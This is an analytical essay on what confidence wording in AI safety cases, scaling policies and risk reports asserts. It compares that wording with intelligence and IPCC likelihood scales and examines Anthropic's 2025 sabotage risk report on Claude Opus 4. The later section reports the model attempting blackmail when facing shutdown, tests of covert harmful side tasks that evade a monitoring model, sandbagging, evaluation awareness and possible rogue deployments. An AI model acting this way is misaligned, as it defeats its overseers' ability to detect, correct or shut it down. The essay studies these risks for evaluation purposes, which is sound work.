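# What Confidence Statements in AI Safety Cases and Scaling Policies Assert

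## What companies claim about dangerous capabilities, and four ways to read the claim

Companies that train the most capable AI models test them for abilities that could contribute to mass harm, such as guiding a novice through making a biological weapon. They then publish their conclusions, usually with some expression of confidence. A company might say that a risk is "very low", that it is "moderately confident" a model lacks an ability, or that it cannot rule the ability out. Companies base decisions about releasing and safeguarding a model on these judgements. Outside evaluators publish similar judgements. *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control*, a page by METR, a research organisation that tests models for dangerous abilities, lists fifteen evaluation reports, from one on GPT-4 and Claude in March 2023 to one on Claude Opus 5.5 in September 2026.

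The wording of such judgements is ambiguous. A company that writes "We have moderate confidence that the model lacks capability X" could be stating a probability, grading the evidence, describing its search for the capability or announcing a decision. A fact may refute the sentence on one reading but not on another.

### The documents

A scaling policy, which many companies call a frontier safety framework, is a company's published set of rules on which model capabilities require which safeguards. Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, published its first in September 2023. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) counts twelve companies with such a policy. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, by the AI governance research centre GovAI, lists California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and the EU AI Act among the laws that have since drawn on the format.

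Nine of the twelve policies contain capability thresholds, levels of dangerous ability at which stronger safeguards are due. Most thresholds are verbal, and companies word them differently, so a model could reach one company's threshold but not a similar one at another company. A model reaches OpenAI's "High" threshold in biology and chemistry when it gives novices meaningful help in creating a known threat, compared with the tools of 2021. Google DeepMind's nearest equivalent depends on the additional harm, at severe scale, that one should expect when actors with low to medium resources have the model's help. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) sets the corresponding threshold at the ability to significantly help people with, for example, an undergraduate science degree to obtain and use chemical or biological weapons with serious potential for catastrophic damage.

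A system card is the document a company publishes with a model, and it includes that model's test results. A risk report is broader. Anthropic's policy calls for one every three to six months, covering all its public models and some internal ones, with a judgement of the risk that remains once safeguards are in place. Statements in a system card are therefore mostly about what a model can do, while those in a risk report are about how likely harm is, given the safeguards and other obstacles to it.

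A low risk rating can rest on a model's lack of capability or on safeguards, and the rating's wording may not show which. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (February 2026) includes a summary table that rates four risks in words rather than numbers. It rates the risk from automated research "very low" and describes Claude Opus 4.6 as far from able to automate the work fully. It rates the risk from known types of chemical and biological weapon "very low but not negligible", although the model has a high level of knowledge in both fields. The weapons rating for this model relies on safeguards, including classifiers that screen requests in real time, vetting of the users whom Anthropic exempts from the screening, and controls against theft of the model. Proof that Opus 4.6 could automate research would therefore undermine the first rating, while proof that it could help a novice make a known weapon might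 not change the weapons rating.

A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. It starts from the assumption that the system is unsafe until someone shows otherwise. It applies to one system, whereas a scaling policy applies to a whole company. Britain formally introduced the format for its nuclear industry in 1965 (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026, *Clear, Compelling Arguments*). *Safety cases for frontier AI* (Buhl, Sett and colleagues, 2024) divides a safety case into the objectives that the system must meet, the arguments that it meets them, the evidence for those arguments, and the scope within which they hold.

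Buhl and colleagues want the developer to explain how confident it is in each claim in the argument and in the conclusion. Their example objective is to keep the yearly probability that the system causes an event with 1,000 or more deaths below one in ten million. *Safety Cases* (Clymer, Gabrieli and colleagues, 2024) also defines the safety case by a probability, and gives 0.1% over the period of deployment as an example of an acceptable maximum for catastrophe. But it makes probabilities for the individual steps optional, so a developer can follow its scheme without showing the reader how doubts about the steps add up.

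### The shape of an inability argument

Most claims that a model lacks a dangerous capability are part of an inability argument, meaning an argument that the model is safe because it cannot do the harmful thing. Clymer and colleagues say the model should be unable to do it in any realistic setting, even on a server that nobody monitors.

The argument starts from a threat, such as a person with some undergraduate biology who wants to make a known pathogen. A red team, a group that takes the attacker's part, works out how the model could help. Domain experts may judge that most such people fail at laboratory technique. The team then designs proxy tasks, which the model's failure on would be evidence that it lacks the wider ability. Here the tasks might test whether the model can get a novice through a laboratory protocol. *Frontier Capability Assessments* (2025), an account of current practice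 from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, calls this kind of test a "bottleneck assessment".

The next step is elicitation, which means getting the model to show its full ability. Clymer and colleagues require fine-tuning, which is further training on the task itself, for example on demonstrations by people who can do it. This gives the model a much better chance of succeeding than a few typed questions would. If it still cannot do the proxy tasks, the developer concludes that it lacks the capability.

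The argument is that a model with capability X could do the proxy tasks, this model cannot do them, and so it lacks X. This is logically valid, so any doubt is about the premises. The proxy tasks may not be necessary for the harm, for example if a novice could pay someone else to do the laboratory work. Evaluators also infer that the model cannot do the tasks from the fact that it did not do them in testing, and that inference is only as good as their attempts to elicit the capability.

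Clymer and colleagues add two conditions that are harder to test at the time of the evaluation. The model must remain incapable as the developer modifies it during deployment, and the red team must be roughly as good as real users at finding dangerous strategies. They concede that the second could be difficult to justify. Users can wrap a model in "scaffolding", software that gives it tools and breaks a job into steps, and a red team will probably not find the best scaffolding for every task. The developer has to argue that the gains from better scaffolding will be small, or promise to watch for them and reassess the model.

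Other tests rely on different assumptions. In a threat simulation, novices attempt a long stretch of the attack scenario, some with the model and some without, and the testers compare success rates. This avoids assuming that laboratory technique is the bottleneck, but it requires human participants and more time. In a less demanding test, a developer compares the new model's benchmark scores with those of an older model that it already considers safe enough. The Frontier Model Forum notes that such automated tests run quickly but often give an incomplete picture. A developer could write "the model lacks X" after any of these tests, and readers couldn't tell from that sentence alone which one it had used.

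### Four readings

The statement "we have moderate confidence that the model lacks X", which is close to wording Anthropic used in 2025 about Claude Opus 4, can be read as a credence, a degree of belief expressed as a probability from 0 to 1. "Moderate" then stands for a number or a range, say 70%, and the speaker should be willing to bet at matching odds. If the model later turns out to have X, that counts against the statement but doesn't refute it, since claims made at 70% should be wrong three times in ten. A long record of such claims is a better test of the speaker than any single claim.

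The same words can instead rate the evidence: how much there is, how good it is, and how consistent it is. This is separate from probability, because two equal probabilities can rest on very different amounts of evidence. Suppose one coin has landed heads 500 times in 1,000 tosses, and another is untested and could be biased to any degree towards either side. For an observer who began by treating every possible bias as equally likely, the probability of heads on the next toss is 50% for both coins. If each coin then lands heads ten times in a row, the probability of another head rises to about 50.5% for the first coin and about 92% for the second, because the observer had much less evidence about the second.

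A company that gives a 10% chance that its model has X may have run several good studies that agree, or it may have one benchmark and a hunch. A flaw in the studies counts against a grade of evidence even if the model turns out to lack X. METR (2026), for instance, found that Anthropic's February report did not adequately support its "very low" rating for automated research. A reviewer can make that objection without believing the risk is high.

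A third way to take the sentence is as an account of search effort: how long, with what skill and by what methods someone looked for X. Testers who spend three months and find nothing may well call themselves moderately confident. How far their failure should move anyone's credence depends on Bayes' rule, which in its odds form reads:

posterior odds = prior odds × likelihood ratio

A claim's prior odds are its odds before the evidence comes in, and its posterior odds are its odds afterward. The likelihood ratio is the probability of the evidence if the claim is true, divided by its probability if the claim is false. Suppose the claim is that the model has X, with a starting probability of 20%, or odds of 1 to 4. The testers then fail to get X out of the model, which would always happen with a model that lacks X. If the method is good, it would happen only 10% of the time with a model that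 has X, so the ratio is 0.1. Multiplying the odds by 0.1 gives 1 to 40, a probability of about 2.4%. If the method is poor and would miss X 90% of the time, the ratio is 0.9 and the probability falls only to about 18%.

Repeating the poor method adds little evidence when the attempts share a defect. If the testers never give the model a tool it needs, the twentieth failure is predictable from the first and has a likelihood ratio close to 1, so three months of such testing can leave a credence almost unchanged. If the twenty failures were independent, their combined likelihood ratio would be 0.9^20, or about 0.12, which is nearly as strong as the single good test.

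AISI, the British government's AI Security Institute, accordingly holds that a red team's failure to find a dangerous capability is credible only alongside a positive argument that the search was reliable, for example that the team had the skill and incentive to succeed. Feakins and colleagues go further and object to the whole style of reasoning. They say developers present a model as safe because they could not find problems with it at deployment, whereas aircraft are safe because of engineering decisions made throughout development, with testing as one step among many. This objection is strong when a developer reports only how hard it searched, but weaker when someone has measured how reliably the search method finds the capability. By Bayes' rule, a good method's failure to find the capability is substantial evidence that the model lacks it. Testers could measure a method's reliability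 by trying it on a model they already know has the capability.

Finally, the company may be using the sentence to announce a decision to treat X as absent and do without the safeguards that X would require. Anthropic announced the opposite decision in the July 2026 system card for Claude Opus 5, writing that "we treat the model as having CB-1 capabilities". CB-1 is its label for abilities relevant to known types of chemical and biological weapons. By writing "treat", Anthropic commits to acting as if the model has these abilities without asserting that it does.

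Decisions depend on stakes as well as beliefs. A 5% chance that X is present may be tolerable if X is writing convincing spam, but not if X could help start a pandemic. Clymer and colleagues recommend lower acceptable probabilities for more extreme harms. Two companies with the same evidence and credence could therefore decide differently without either being wrong about its model. Anyone who contests the decision has to argue about how harmful an error would be, or about whether the company followed its own policy.

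Published statements often mix these readings. In February 2026 Anthropic announced that it had determined that Claude Opus 4.6 did not cross the policy's threshold for automated AI research. It added that "confidently ruling out" the threshold was becoming harder and required assessments "more subjective than we would like". The determination is a decision, and the added remark is a judgement that the evidence for it is not very strong. The February risk report's entry for novel chemical and biological weapons, "Low risk, but with substantial uncertainty", combines a likelihood with a judgement of the evidence, which intelligence analysts and climate scientists rate on separate scales. Google DeepMind made a similar distinction in its November 2025 report on Gemini 3 Pro. It called its estimates of harm from weapons scenarios "highly uncertain" for lack of historical and empirical data,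 but still considered them useful for deciding which scenarios to prioritise.

### What is the proposition, and what would count against it?

Two questions apply to any such statement: what exactly is the proposition, and what finding would count against it?

What the claim means depends first on how the policy defines X, including the baseline for comparison. OpenAI measures help to novices against the tools available in 2021. Anthropic's threshold for novel weapons uses as its baseline a world with access only to the best AI models of 2023. If a study found that novices with the new model did no better than novices with today's internet, including other chatbots, it would be weak evidence about either threshold, because the control group already has much of the help being measured.

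Some thresholds make it easy to describe what would contradict a company's claim that it hasn't crossed them. One of the two ways to cross Anthropic's threshold for automated AI research is a doubling of the pace of AI progress that is plausibly due in large part to automation. The policy gives an example. If effective scale, a combined measure of computing power and better algorithms, grows ninefold in a normal year, it would grow about 81-fold at double the pace. People can still dispute the cause of a gain like that, but they know what to look for. The June 2026 system card for Claude Sonnet 5 is much less specific. It rates the model's alignment risk, roughly the risk that the model itself acts against its developers' intentions, as "very low", "though higher than for previous Sonnet models". The label stayed the same even though the risk had risen. Without an upper limit for "very low",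 a reader cannot tell how much further the risk could rise before the statement became false.

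## How intelligence agencies and climate scientists separate likelihood from confidence

Intelligence analysts and climate scientists also publish judgements that they cannot prove. Both use written standards that assign probability ranges to words such as "unlikely", and both rate the basis for a judgement separately from its probability.

In March 1951 a National Intelligence Estimate, a joint judgement by the US intelligence agencies, called a Soviet-bloc attack on Yugoslavia a "serious possibility". Sherman Kent recalls in *Words of Estimative Probability* (1964) that a State Department official asked him what odds the phrase stood for. Kent had meant about 65 to 35 in favour of an attack, but the official had assumed much lower odds. Kent then asked the other members of the board that had agreed on the wording what odds they had meant, and their answers ranged from 20% to 80%.

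Kent and a colleague drew up a table that assigned probabilities to five expressions. "Almost certain" meant 93%, give or take about 6 points, and "probable" meant 75%, give or take about 12. The middle expression stood for even chances. "Probably not" meant 30%, give or take 10, and "almost certainly not" meant 7%, give or take 5. The table had gaps, so a probability of 15% had no word. Some colleagues, whom Kent called "poets", objected that the table gave language a bogus precision and that many readers would still miss the intended meaning. Kent gave up trying to get the agencies to agree on a vocabulary.

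### Likelihood words

US intelligence agencies now have a compulsory vocabulary for likelihood, set out in *Analytic Standards* (2015), also known as Intelligence Community Directive 203. The directive comes from the Office of the Director of National Intelligence (ODNI), which sets rules for all the agencies. An analyst who states a likelihood must use one of seven terms or its matching synonym, such as "highly improbable" for "very unlikely".

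The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), the United Nations body that assesses climate research, has its own scale. Mastrandrea, Field and colleagues (2010), in *Guidance Note for Lead Authors of the IPCC Fifth Assessment Report*, set it out as follows, beside the ODNI bands:

| Term | US intelligence | IPCC |
|---|---|---|
| Exceptionally unlikely | no such term | 0–1% |
| Almost no chance | 1–5% | no such term |
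| Very unlikely | 5–20% | 0–10% |
| Unlikely | 20–45% | 0–33% |
| Roughly even chance; about as likely as not | 45–55% | 33–66% |
| Likely | 55–80% | 66–100% |
| Very likely | 80–95% | 90–100% |
| Almost certain; virtually certain | 95–99% | 99–100% |

The same term can therefore mean different probabilities. A US intelligence analyst would call an event with a 15% chance "very unlikely", but a climate scientist would call it only "unlikely". The climate scientist would use "very unlikely" for a 3% chance, which the analyst would describe as "almost no chance".

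The scales also differ in structure. The ODNI bands are adjacent, so "very unlikely" sets both a lower limit of 5% and an upper limit of 20%. Most IPCC bands are nested, and "very unlikely" sets only an upper limit. Anything "very unlikely" in the IPCC sense is also "unlikely", though authors would normally choose the stronger term. Mastrandrea and colleagues describe the IPCC boundaries as fuzzy and prefer a specific range, such as 90–95%, wherever there is enough information to give one. They also forbid using "about as likely as not" to mean that nobody knows.

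### Confidence levels

ODNI asks analysts to explain both how likely an event is and how confident they are in the basis for that judgement. Their confidence may rest on the logic of the argument, the quantity and quality of the sources, and their understanding of the topic. The usual levels of high, moderate and low confidence come from the National Intelligence Council, which produces the joint estimates. ODNI doesn't define these levels in the directive.

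Analysts must not state a confidence level and a degree of likelihood in the same sentence. Robert Cardillo, then a deputy director of national intelligence, had introduced separate statements of the two for the President's Daily Brief in 2013, after senior readers complained that confidence statements were confusing. Kent had seen a related problem with "we believe it likely". If "believe" and "likely" each mean 75%, multiplying them gives about 56%, barely better than even. Writers almost never intend that. They add "we believe" out of modesty, and Kent wanted readers to ignore it and take the odds from "likely" alone.

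The IPCC procedure has an extra step. Authors first grade the evidence as limited, medium or robust, according to its type, amount, quality and consistency. They then grade agreement as low, medium or high. The two grades form a grid of nine cells, and confidence rises with both. Authors use the grid to assign one of five confidence levels: very low, low, medium, high or very high. If evidence is limited and agreement is low, they report those two grades and assign no confidence level.

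Mastrandrea and colleagues state that confidence "should not be interpreted probabilistically", so "medium confidence" does not mean 50%. They allow authors who give a probability to leave out the confidence level only if it is high or very high. Readers can therefore infer that the evidence is good when an IPCC report says "very unlikely" without a confidence level, but not when a US intelligence analyst does.

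The guidance note also requires authors to give a "traceable account" of the evidence and agreement behind each key finding. If one finding depends on another, they should rate the two separately. Because groups tend to converge on a view and become overconfident in it, Mastrandrea and colleagues suggest that each author write down an estimate before discussion starts. They also warn that authors may stay too close to figures from earlier reports.

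### How readers take the words

Definitions help only if readers apply them. Budescu, Broomell and Por (2009), in *Improving Communication of Uncertainty in the Reports of the Intergovernmental Panel*, tested whether they do, using 223 volunteers from the University of Illinois community. Each volunteer read 13 sentences from the IPCC's 2007 report, a few slightly altered, and gave a best estimate of the probability each sentence was meant to convey, along with the lowest and highest values that would fit. One group saw only the sentences. A second could open the IPCC's table of definitions at any time. Two more groups saw a numerical range beside each probability term. One of these groups saw the IPCC's own range, and the other saw a narrower range inside it.

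The table made little difference. Only 4.6% of volunteers without the table and 7.5% of those with it gave a range for "very unlikely" that fell entirely within the IPCC's limits. In these two groups the median best estimate for the term was 33%, while the IPCC's upper limit is 10%. Among volunteers who saw a range in the sentence itself, the median was 17%. Across the four main terms, the share of best estimates outside the IPCC's limits fell from 53% to 41%.

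Some of the sentences were hard to read. For example, a reader could easily lose track of the second negative in the statement that it is very unlikely that heat waves "will not continue to become more frequent". But Budescu and colleagues found no systematic differences between sentences that used the same term, so awkward wording probably doesn't explain the result.

*Improving communication of uncertainty in the IPCC reports* (Budescu, 2016) summarises a much larger survey that found the same pattern, with almost 11,000 valid responses from 25 samples in 17 languages. In every sample, people read the IPCC's likelihood terms as closer to 50% than intended, and including numbers in the text brought their readings closer to the definitions.

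Another remedy is to change the definitions to fit how readers use the terms. Ho, Budescu and colleagues (2015), in *Improving the communication of uncertainty in climate science and intelligence analysis*, used the answers of the survey's US respondents to find the ranges that best matched ordinary usage. "Very unlikely", for example, became 0–15%. They then tested these ranges on the British and Australian answers. Roughly 40 to 50% of best estimates fell within the new ranges, compared with 25 to 27% for the IPCC's, even though the respondents had the IPCC's table in front of them. About half or more of the estimates still fell outside the new ranges, so better definitions alone would not solve the problem.

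These readers were mostly members of the public reading about the climate, and professionals who read system cards may do better. But Kent's board members were also professionals, and they had written the sentence themselves.

### What confidence adds to a probability

In 2002, US intelligence agencies judged with "high confidence" that Iraq was continuing its chemical, biological, nuclear and missile programmes. Friedman and Zeckhauser (2018), in *Analytic Confidence and Political Decision Making*, point out that "high confidence" could have meant that the probability was 90%, or that it was nearer 60% and most analysts thought that estimate was right. There was little discussion at the time of which meaning was intended.

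The directive has not settled the matter. A 2019 paper from the National Intelligence University, a US government institution, made public only in 2024, attributes much of the trouble to the directive's first version, from 2007, which did not define confidence levels. Agencies adopted the same three levels but disagreed on the criteria. All of them gave most weight to the quality of sources, while some also counted the number of assumptions, the difficulty of the question or the potential for deception. Analysts seemed to default to "moderate" in most products. According to the paper, the same factors affect both the probability and the confidence level, so it is hard to say what the confidence level adds. Its options for reform include replacing confidence levels altogether.

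The IPCC's scale is open to some of the same criticism. Its inputs are evidence and agreement, but Mastrandrea and colleagues allow authors to assign different confidence levels to the same combination of the two, so two teams could follow the guidance correctly and report different levels.

Friedman and Zeckhauser agree that "confidence" is too vague and split it into three parts. Reliability of the available evidence is how much a judgement rests on facts about the case rather than on the analyst's prior assumptions. Range of reasonable opinion is how much sensible people could differ about the right probability. Responsiveness to new information is how much the analyst expects the estimate to change with further study, given the time and money available. Each has a mathematical definition in terms of second-order uncertainty, which is uncertainty about which probability estimate is right,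 expressed as a spread of belief over the possible estimates.

Separating likelihood from confidence helps with a case that the university's authors call nonsensical, in which an analyst thinks an event almost certain but has low confidence in that judgement. Friedman and Zeckhauser give an ordinary example. Before running any tests, a doctor can tell a patient that she very probably doesn't have a rare disease, simply because few people have it. The doctor is giving an extreme probability with little evidence about this particular patient. An AI company is in a similar position if it says that a small new model very probably lacks a dangerous ability because earlier models of that size lacked it. The claim may be right, but it isn't based on evidence from the model itself.

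Responsiveness, or how much an estimate could change with new information, matters most for deciding when to act. Suppose two companies each put the probability that a model has a dangerous ability at 5%, and each would withhold a model at anything above 10%. The first expects another month of testing to leave its estimate between 4% and 6%. The second expects a 90% chance that its estimate will fall to 1% and a 10% chance that it will rise to 41%, which also averages 5%. Waiting cannot change the first company's decision, but the second has a 10% chance of learning that it should withhold the model, so it has a reason to wait that the 5% estimate does not show.

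Friedman and Zeckhauser surveyed 223 national security officials at the US National War College to find out whether decision makers use these distinctions. Each official read three scenarios: a hostage rescue, a drone strike and a restriction on air travel. The researchers randomly varied the stated probability by 15 points, for example giving a 60% or 75% chance that the hostages were in a certain compound. They separately varied a short phrase about each part of confidence. The officials then rated on seven-point scales whether to act, whether to gather more information, and whether the action would be hard to defend.

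All three parts affected the answers, though the effect of reliable evidence on support for acting narrowly missed statistical significance (p = 0.06). Disagreement among analysts mattered most when further study was unlikely to help. In that case, average support for delay was 5.01 when the analysts disagreed substantially and 4.31 when they mostly agreed. When further study could change the assessment, officials favoured delay about equally either way.

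In a second experiment, 1,000 people recruited online made political forecasts and rated each one on all three parts. They gave all three the same rating only 17% of the time, and their ratings differed from question to question in consistent ways. So even untrained people can draw the distinctions. The experiment did not test whether forecasts with better ratings were more accurate, which a company would need to know before relying on such ratings. Friedman and Zeckhauser also do not offer cut-offs for "high" or "moderate". Their reply is more useful as a reason to report the three parts separately than as a way to fix the single label.

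### The words AI companies use

"We have moderate confidence that the model lacks X" would comply with ODNI's rule because it contains no likelihood term. But under either standard it gives no probability, and a reader would be wrong to convert "moderate" into 70%. An intelligence analyst would need a second sentence to say how likely it is that the model lacks X.

An IPCC author would first grade evidence and agreement. The IPCC assesses literature from many independent groups. But if the only people who have studied an AI model work for the company that built it, their agreement is weaker evidence, because they share data, methods and probably assumptions.

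Risk ratings such as Anthropic's "very low" fit neither scale. In IPCC vocabulary, "very low" is a level of confidence, so a climate scientist might take it to mean that the evidence is poor. Risk also combines probability with severity, as Mastrandrea and colleagues note, and the rating does not show how much each contributed.

If a reader nonetheless takes "very low risk" of a catastrophe to mean that one is "very unlikely", the probability could be as high as 10% on the IPCC scale, and between 5% and 20% on the ODNI scale. These ranges are far too coarse for catastrophic risk. The safety-case proposals described earlier use limits such as 0.1% over a deployment, or one in ten million per year for an event with 1,000 or more deaths. ODNI has no term for anything below 1%. The IPCC's lowest band runs from zero to 1%, but its upper end is 100,000 times the stricter of those two limits. Redefining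 the words to suit readers would make this worse, since Ho and colleagues' version of "very unlikely" extends to 15%.

Likelihood terms also need a time period. If a catastrophe has a 10% chance of happening in any year, independently of other years, the chance of at least one in ten years is 1 − 0.9^10, or about 65%. On the ODNI scale, that catastrophe is "very unlikely" in any one year but "likely" over ten years.

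In 2024 a contributor to an online forum proposed that AI safety researchers adopt the IPCC's likelihood terms, especially in public documents. The contributor argued that climate scientists had used and refined defined terms for some thirty years in a field just as controversial. The proposal covered only the likelihood scale, so it would have given researchers a standard way to write "very unlikely" but no standard way to grade the evidence.

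Several commenters preferred other conventions. One suggested putting the range in brackets after the word, since hardly any readers of AI safety papers would know the definitions. The Illinois experiment supports this, because numbers in the sentence helped readers far more than a table did. Another commenter pointed to the British government's scale, whose bands do not overlap. The proposer answered that researchers more often want to say that something is at least 66% likely than that its probability is between 56% and 70%. That seems right for safety claims, where the reader mainly needs an upper limit on the danger. "Very unlikely" gives an upper limit on both the IPCC and ODNI scales, but on the ODNI scale it also means that the chance is at least 5%.

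The proposer had already noted that if "virtually certain" covers everything from 99% up, no separate term is left for 99.9% or 99.99%, and thought writers should probably give numbers at those extremes. Companies may hesitate to do so for fear of false precision. But the IPCC defines "exceptionally unlikely" as 1% or less, so a company needs the same evidence to use that phrase as to state the number.

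## "Moderately confident": Anthropic's 2025 report on sabotage by Claude Opus 4

The *Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (Anthropic, 2025) assesses the risk of sabotage by Claude Opus 4, Anthropic's most capable model when the work began. It defines sabotage as harmful actions that a model takes on its own initiative and that contribute significantly to a later catastrophe. Examples include tampering with safety research and copying itself to an outside server. The assessment excludes harm in which people's malicious intentions play the central part.

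The report was a practice run. Anthropic's scaling policy required such a case only for models beyond a threshold that Opus 4 had not reached, so no decision about the model depended on it under the policy. In the post announcing the report, *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report*, Bowman, Wagner and colleagues (2025) explain that they avoided the term "safety case" because they were describing the level of risk they believed existed, not arguing that it met a level fixed in advance. In a talk about the project, *Lessons Learned from the First Misalignment Safety Case*, Bowman (2025) says that in other fields the term also implies rigorous methods grounded in decades of frequency statistics, which AI safety doesn't have. The report's confidence statements are therefore judgements about the model rather than announcements of a decision, but readers have no stated limit to compare the risk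 with.

### Two propositions in one sentence

Anthropic rates the risk of sabotage as "very low, but not completely negligible". It says it is "moderately confident that Opus 4 does not have consistent, coherent dangerous goals" and that the model cannot "reliably execute complex sabotage strategies while avoiding detection".

The sentence could express moderate confidence in each proposition or in both together. Anthropic doesn't give a number for "moderate", but if it meant 70% for each proposition and the two were independent, the probability that both are true would be 49%.

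The qualifiers narrow both propositions. The claim about goals rules out only "consistent, coherent" ones, so refuting it would require finding the same dangerous goal across unrelated settings. In extreme test scenarios, Opus 4 sometimes tried to blackmail people who it believed were about to shut it down. Anthropic does not count this against the claim, because the behaviour depended on the scenario and the model almost always described openly what it was doing. Elsewhere, Anthropic allows that the model may take clearly misaligned actions in rare, isolated contexts.

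The claim about ability depends heavily on what "reliably" means. In one test, the model had to complete a harmful side task alongside an ordinary one without arousing the suspicion of a second model monitoring it. Opus 4 succeeded in 26% of attempts when it could reason privately, and in none when it reasoned at length where the monitor could read it. Anthropic considers these rates low but does not specify what rate would count as reliable.

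A plan's chance of success depends on how many steps it has. If each step has an independent 26% chance of success and any failure exposes the plan, a five-step plan succeeds about 0.1% of the time and a one-step plan succeeds 26% of the time. Anthropic therefore claims strong reassurance about long, covert operations and less about one-off actions.

### Other uses of "confident"

Anthropic also says it is "reasonably confident" in its overall assessment because of the wide variety of direct and indirect evidence. This resembles an IPCC confidence level. The report has no scale showing whether "reasonably" is stronger than "moderately". It could be stronger without contradiction, since the overall assessment also relies on monitoring, security and limits on what the model can access.

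Anthropic writes that it lacks "high confidence in our elicitation" for its sabotage tests and that further prompting could plausibly improve the model's performance noticeably. "Confidence" here describes how hard Anthropic searched for the model's best performance. For the test with the side task, it tried various prompts and a small fine-tuning run, which failed to produce competent behaviour. It refined the prompts by hand for a test of whether the model could secretly underperform at research, and used only standard prompts for a test of whether it could time rare acts of sabotage to avoid inspection. Clymer and colleagues, who require fine-tuning in an inability argument, would probably find this insufficient, although Anthropic notes that light fine-tuning had barely helped slightly older models on similar tasks.

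Anthropic gives little weight to the model's failures in these tests. Most of its assurance about the model's ability to deceive comes from experience with earlier models and from Opus 4's general unreliability at complex work.

In one sentence about monitoring, Anthropic says it is "reasonably confident" that a model like Opus 4 "would be likely to be detected" if it attempted many actions strongly suggestive of sabotage. A reader cannot tell whether "reasonably confident" lowers the probability expressed by "likely" or describes the strength of the evidence behind it. ODNI's rule against putting confidence and likelihood in the same sentence is meant to prevent this ambiguity.

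### How the conclusion depends on three claims

Anthropic supports its assessment with three general claims:

- **Claim 1:** Opus 4 is unreliable at highly complex tasks, especially those that need more than tens of minutes of independent work.
- **Claim 2:** On complex tasks, it cannot reliably hide its reasoning or cover its tracks, even when told to.
- **Claim 3:** It is unlikely to have dangerous goals that are stable across interactions.

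The evidence for Claim 1 includes capability tests and everyday mistakes, such as errors in two-digit arithmetic. Claim 1 supports Claim 2, since a model that makes obvious mistakes in long tasks should also make them when the task is secret. Claim 3 rests mainly on an alignment audit, which searched for hidden goals and deceptive behaviour using well over a dozen methods and hundreds of hours of human testing. The audit would be weak evidence if the model could fool it, and Anthropic uses Claim 2 to argue that the model could not do so.

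This dependence affects how much the claims can lower the risk. Suppose again that the two propositions in Anthropic's sentence each have a 30% chance of being false. Complex sabotage in pursuit of a lasting goal would require both to be false. If they are independent, the probability of that is 9%. But a model that can hide complex plans can probably also hide its goals from an audit. If the two propositions were always false together, that probability would be 30%.

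Bowman recalls that the team had hoped to make three largely independent arguments: that the model could not commit catastrophic sabotage, that it did not intend to, and that Anthropic would catch it if it tried. None was strong enough alone. The first fell short because current models could already do considerable harm through simple sabotage if nobody monitored them. The second almost worked, but the team could not rule out rare failures in which an unusual context makes the model depart from its normal behaviour. The third fell short because neither Anthropic nor its competitors had all the monitoring infrastructure they would need.

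The team instead examined nine pathways to catastrophe, rating each by how often the model would have to misbehave and how complex its actions would have to be. Claims 1 and 2 give the most reassurance about complex pathways, and Claim 3 about those that require frequent misbehaviour in many contexts. None of the claims gives much reassurance about leaks of confidential information, which could take a single simple action. Anthropic considers leaks the pathway most likely to lead to a significant incident, but expects them to contribute much less to catastrophe than the more direct pathways.

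Anthropic calls its findings on capabilities, alignment and safeguards "all load-bearing", meaning that a substantial change in any of them could substantially raise the risk. It also lists circumstances that would call the assessment into doubt. One is a study showing that a similar model can get past the full set of audit methods and still carry out one of the pathways. Another is a new method that cuts a model's failure rate on any of the sabotage tests to less than half that of Opus 4. For the 26% result, the failure rate would have to drop from 74% to below 37%, which means a success rate above 63%. Unlike the phrase "moderately confident", this condition is one that anyone can check by repeating the tests.

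The same list limits how long the conclusion lasts. Anthropic applied the conclusion to Opus 4.1 but not to Sonnet 4.5 or Haiku 4.5, partly because both showed more evaluation awareness, the ability to recognise that they were being tested. According to METR's *Progress Report* (2026), AI agents inside leading companies plausibly had the ability and motive to start a minimal "rogue deployment", in which agents run without human knowledge.

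### Could Anthropic have given a range?

Anthropic gives no probability for the overall risk, explaining that it does not understand the pathways well enough to reach "a consensus on a precise probabilistic estimate of risk". This is a good reason not to publish a single agreed figure, but it does not justify withholding a range or individual estimates.

*Guidance on Uncertainty Analysis in Scientific Assessments* (Benford, Halldorsson and colleagues, 2018) gives the European Food Safety Authority a procedure for assessors who feel very uncertain. They start with the full range from 0 to 100% and rule out the parts they do not find credible. If they cannot rule out anything, they report the question as inconclusive. Under the guidance, experts who find their own figures too precise should adjust them. Anthropic could have ruled out much of that range, since anyone who calls a risk "very low"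 has already ruled out 50% and presumably 10% too.

Groups can also agree on a range without an exact calculation. In the *Scientific report on the analysis of the 2‐year compulsory intensified monitoring* of atypical scrapie, a brain disease of sheep and goats, the working group settled its probability ranges by discussion. Groups that cannot agree can publish their disagreement. For *AI Persuasion as a Threat to Human Control*, Levy, Yang and Pelrine (2026) asked eight researchers to rank, by risk, five scenarios in which an AI persuades people to weaken their control over AI. Almost every scenario received every rank, and the paper reports the full spread.

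*The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025) quotes an international report that found expert opinion on the likelihood of loss of control over the next several years "varies greatly". But the same passage describes broad agreement that the AI systems of the time lacked the necessary capabilities. Anthropic was assessing one of those systems, so its researchers probably had less to disagree about than forecasters did.

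Anthropic had a better reason for caution than the one it gave, because the outcome it was assessing was poorly defined. Benford and colleagues require a question to be defined well enough that someone could, at least in principle, determine the true answer. "Contribute significantly to later catastrophic outcomes" does not meet that standard, because it sets no time period, no size for the catastrophe and no test of what counts as a significant contribution. Two authors could agree on everything Opus 4 was likely to do and still give probabilities of 0.1% and 5%, so even a range would mean little without a clearer definition.

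The appendix contains relative estimates. Anthropic suggests that automated monitoring that covers most internal use and can intervene could reduce the risk by more than a factor of ten, and that ready-made monitoring for experimental agents could reduce it by up to half. Without a baseline, a tenfold reduction could be from 1% to 0.1% or from 0.01% to 0.001%. To make these estimates, Anthropic must have had some idea of how much of the risk each measure would address. Even a wide range, such as 0.001% to 1%, would have shown readers whether "very low" was compatible with the 0.1% limit that Clymer and colleagues use as an example.

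### METR's separate ratings

Anthropic asked METR and an internal team to review the report, and both accepted its conclusion about the level of risk. METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025) rates the main claims on three dimensions. Adequacy of information measures whether Anthropic explained its evidence clearly or left gaps it could easily have filled. Analytical rigour measures whether the reasoning supports the claim and whether Anthropic judged the strength of its evidence correctly. Agreement is METR's view of whether evidence from the report or elsewhere strongly supports the claim.

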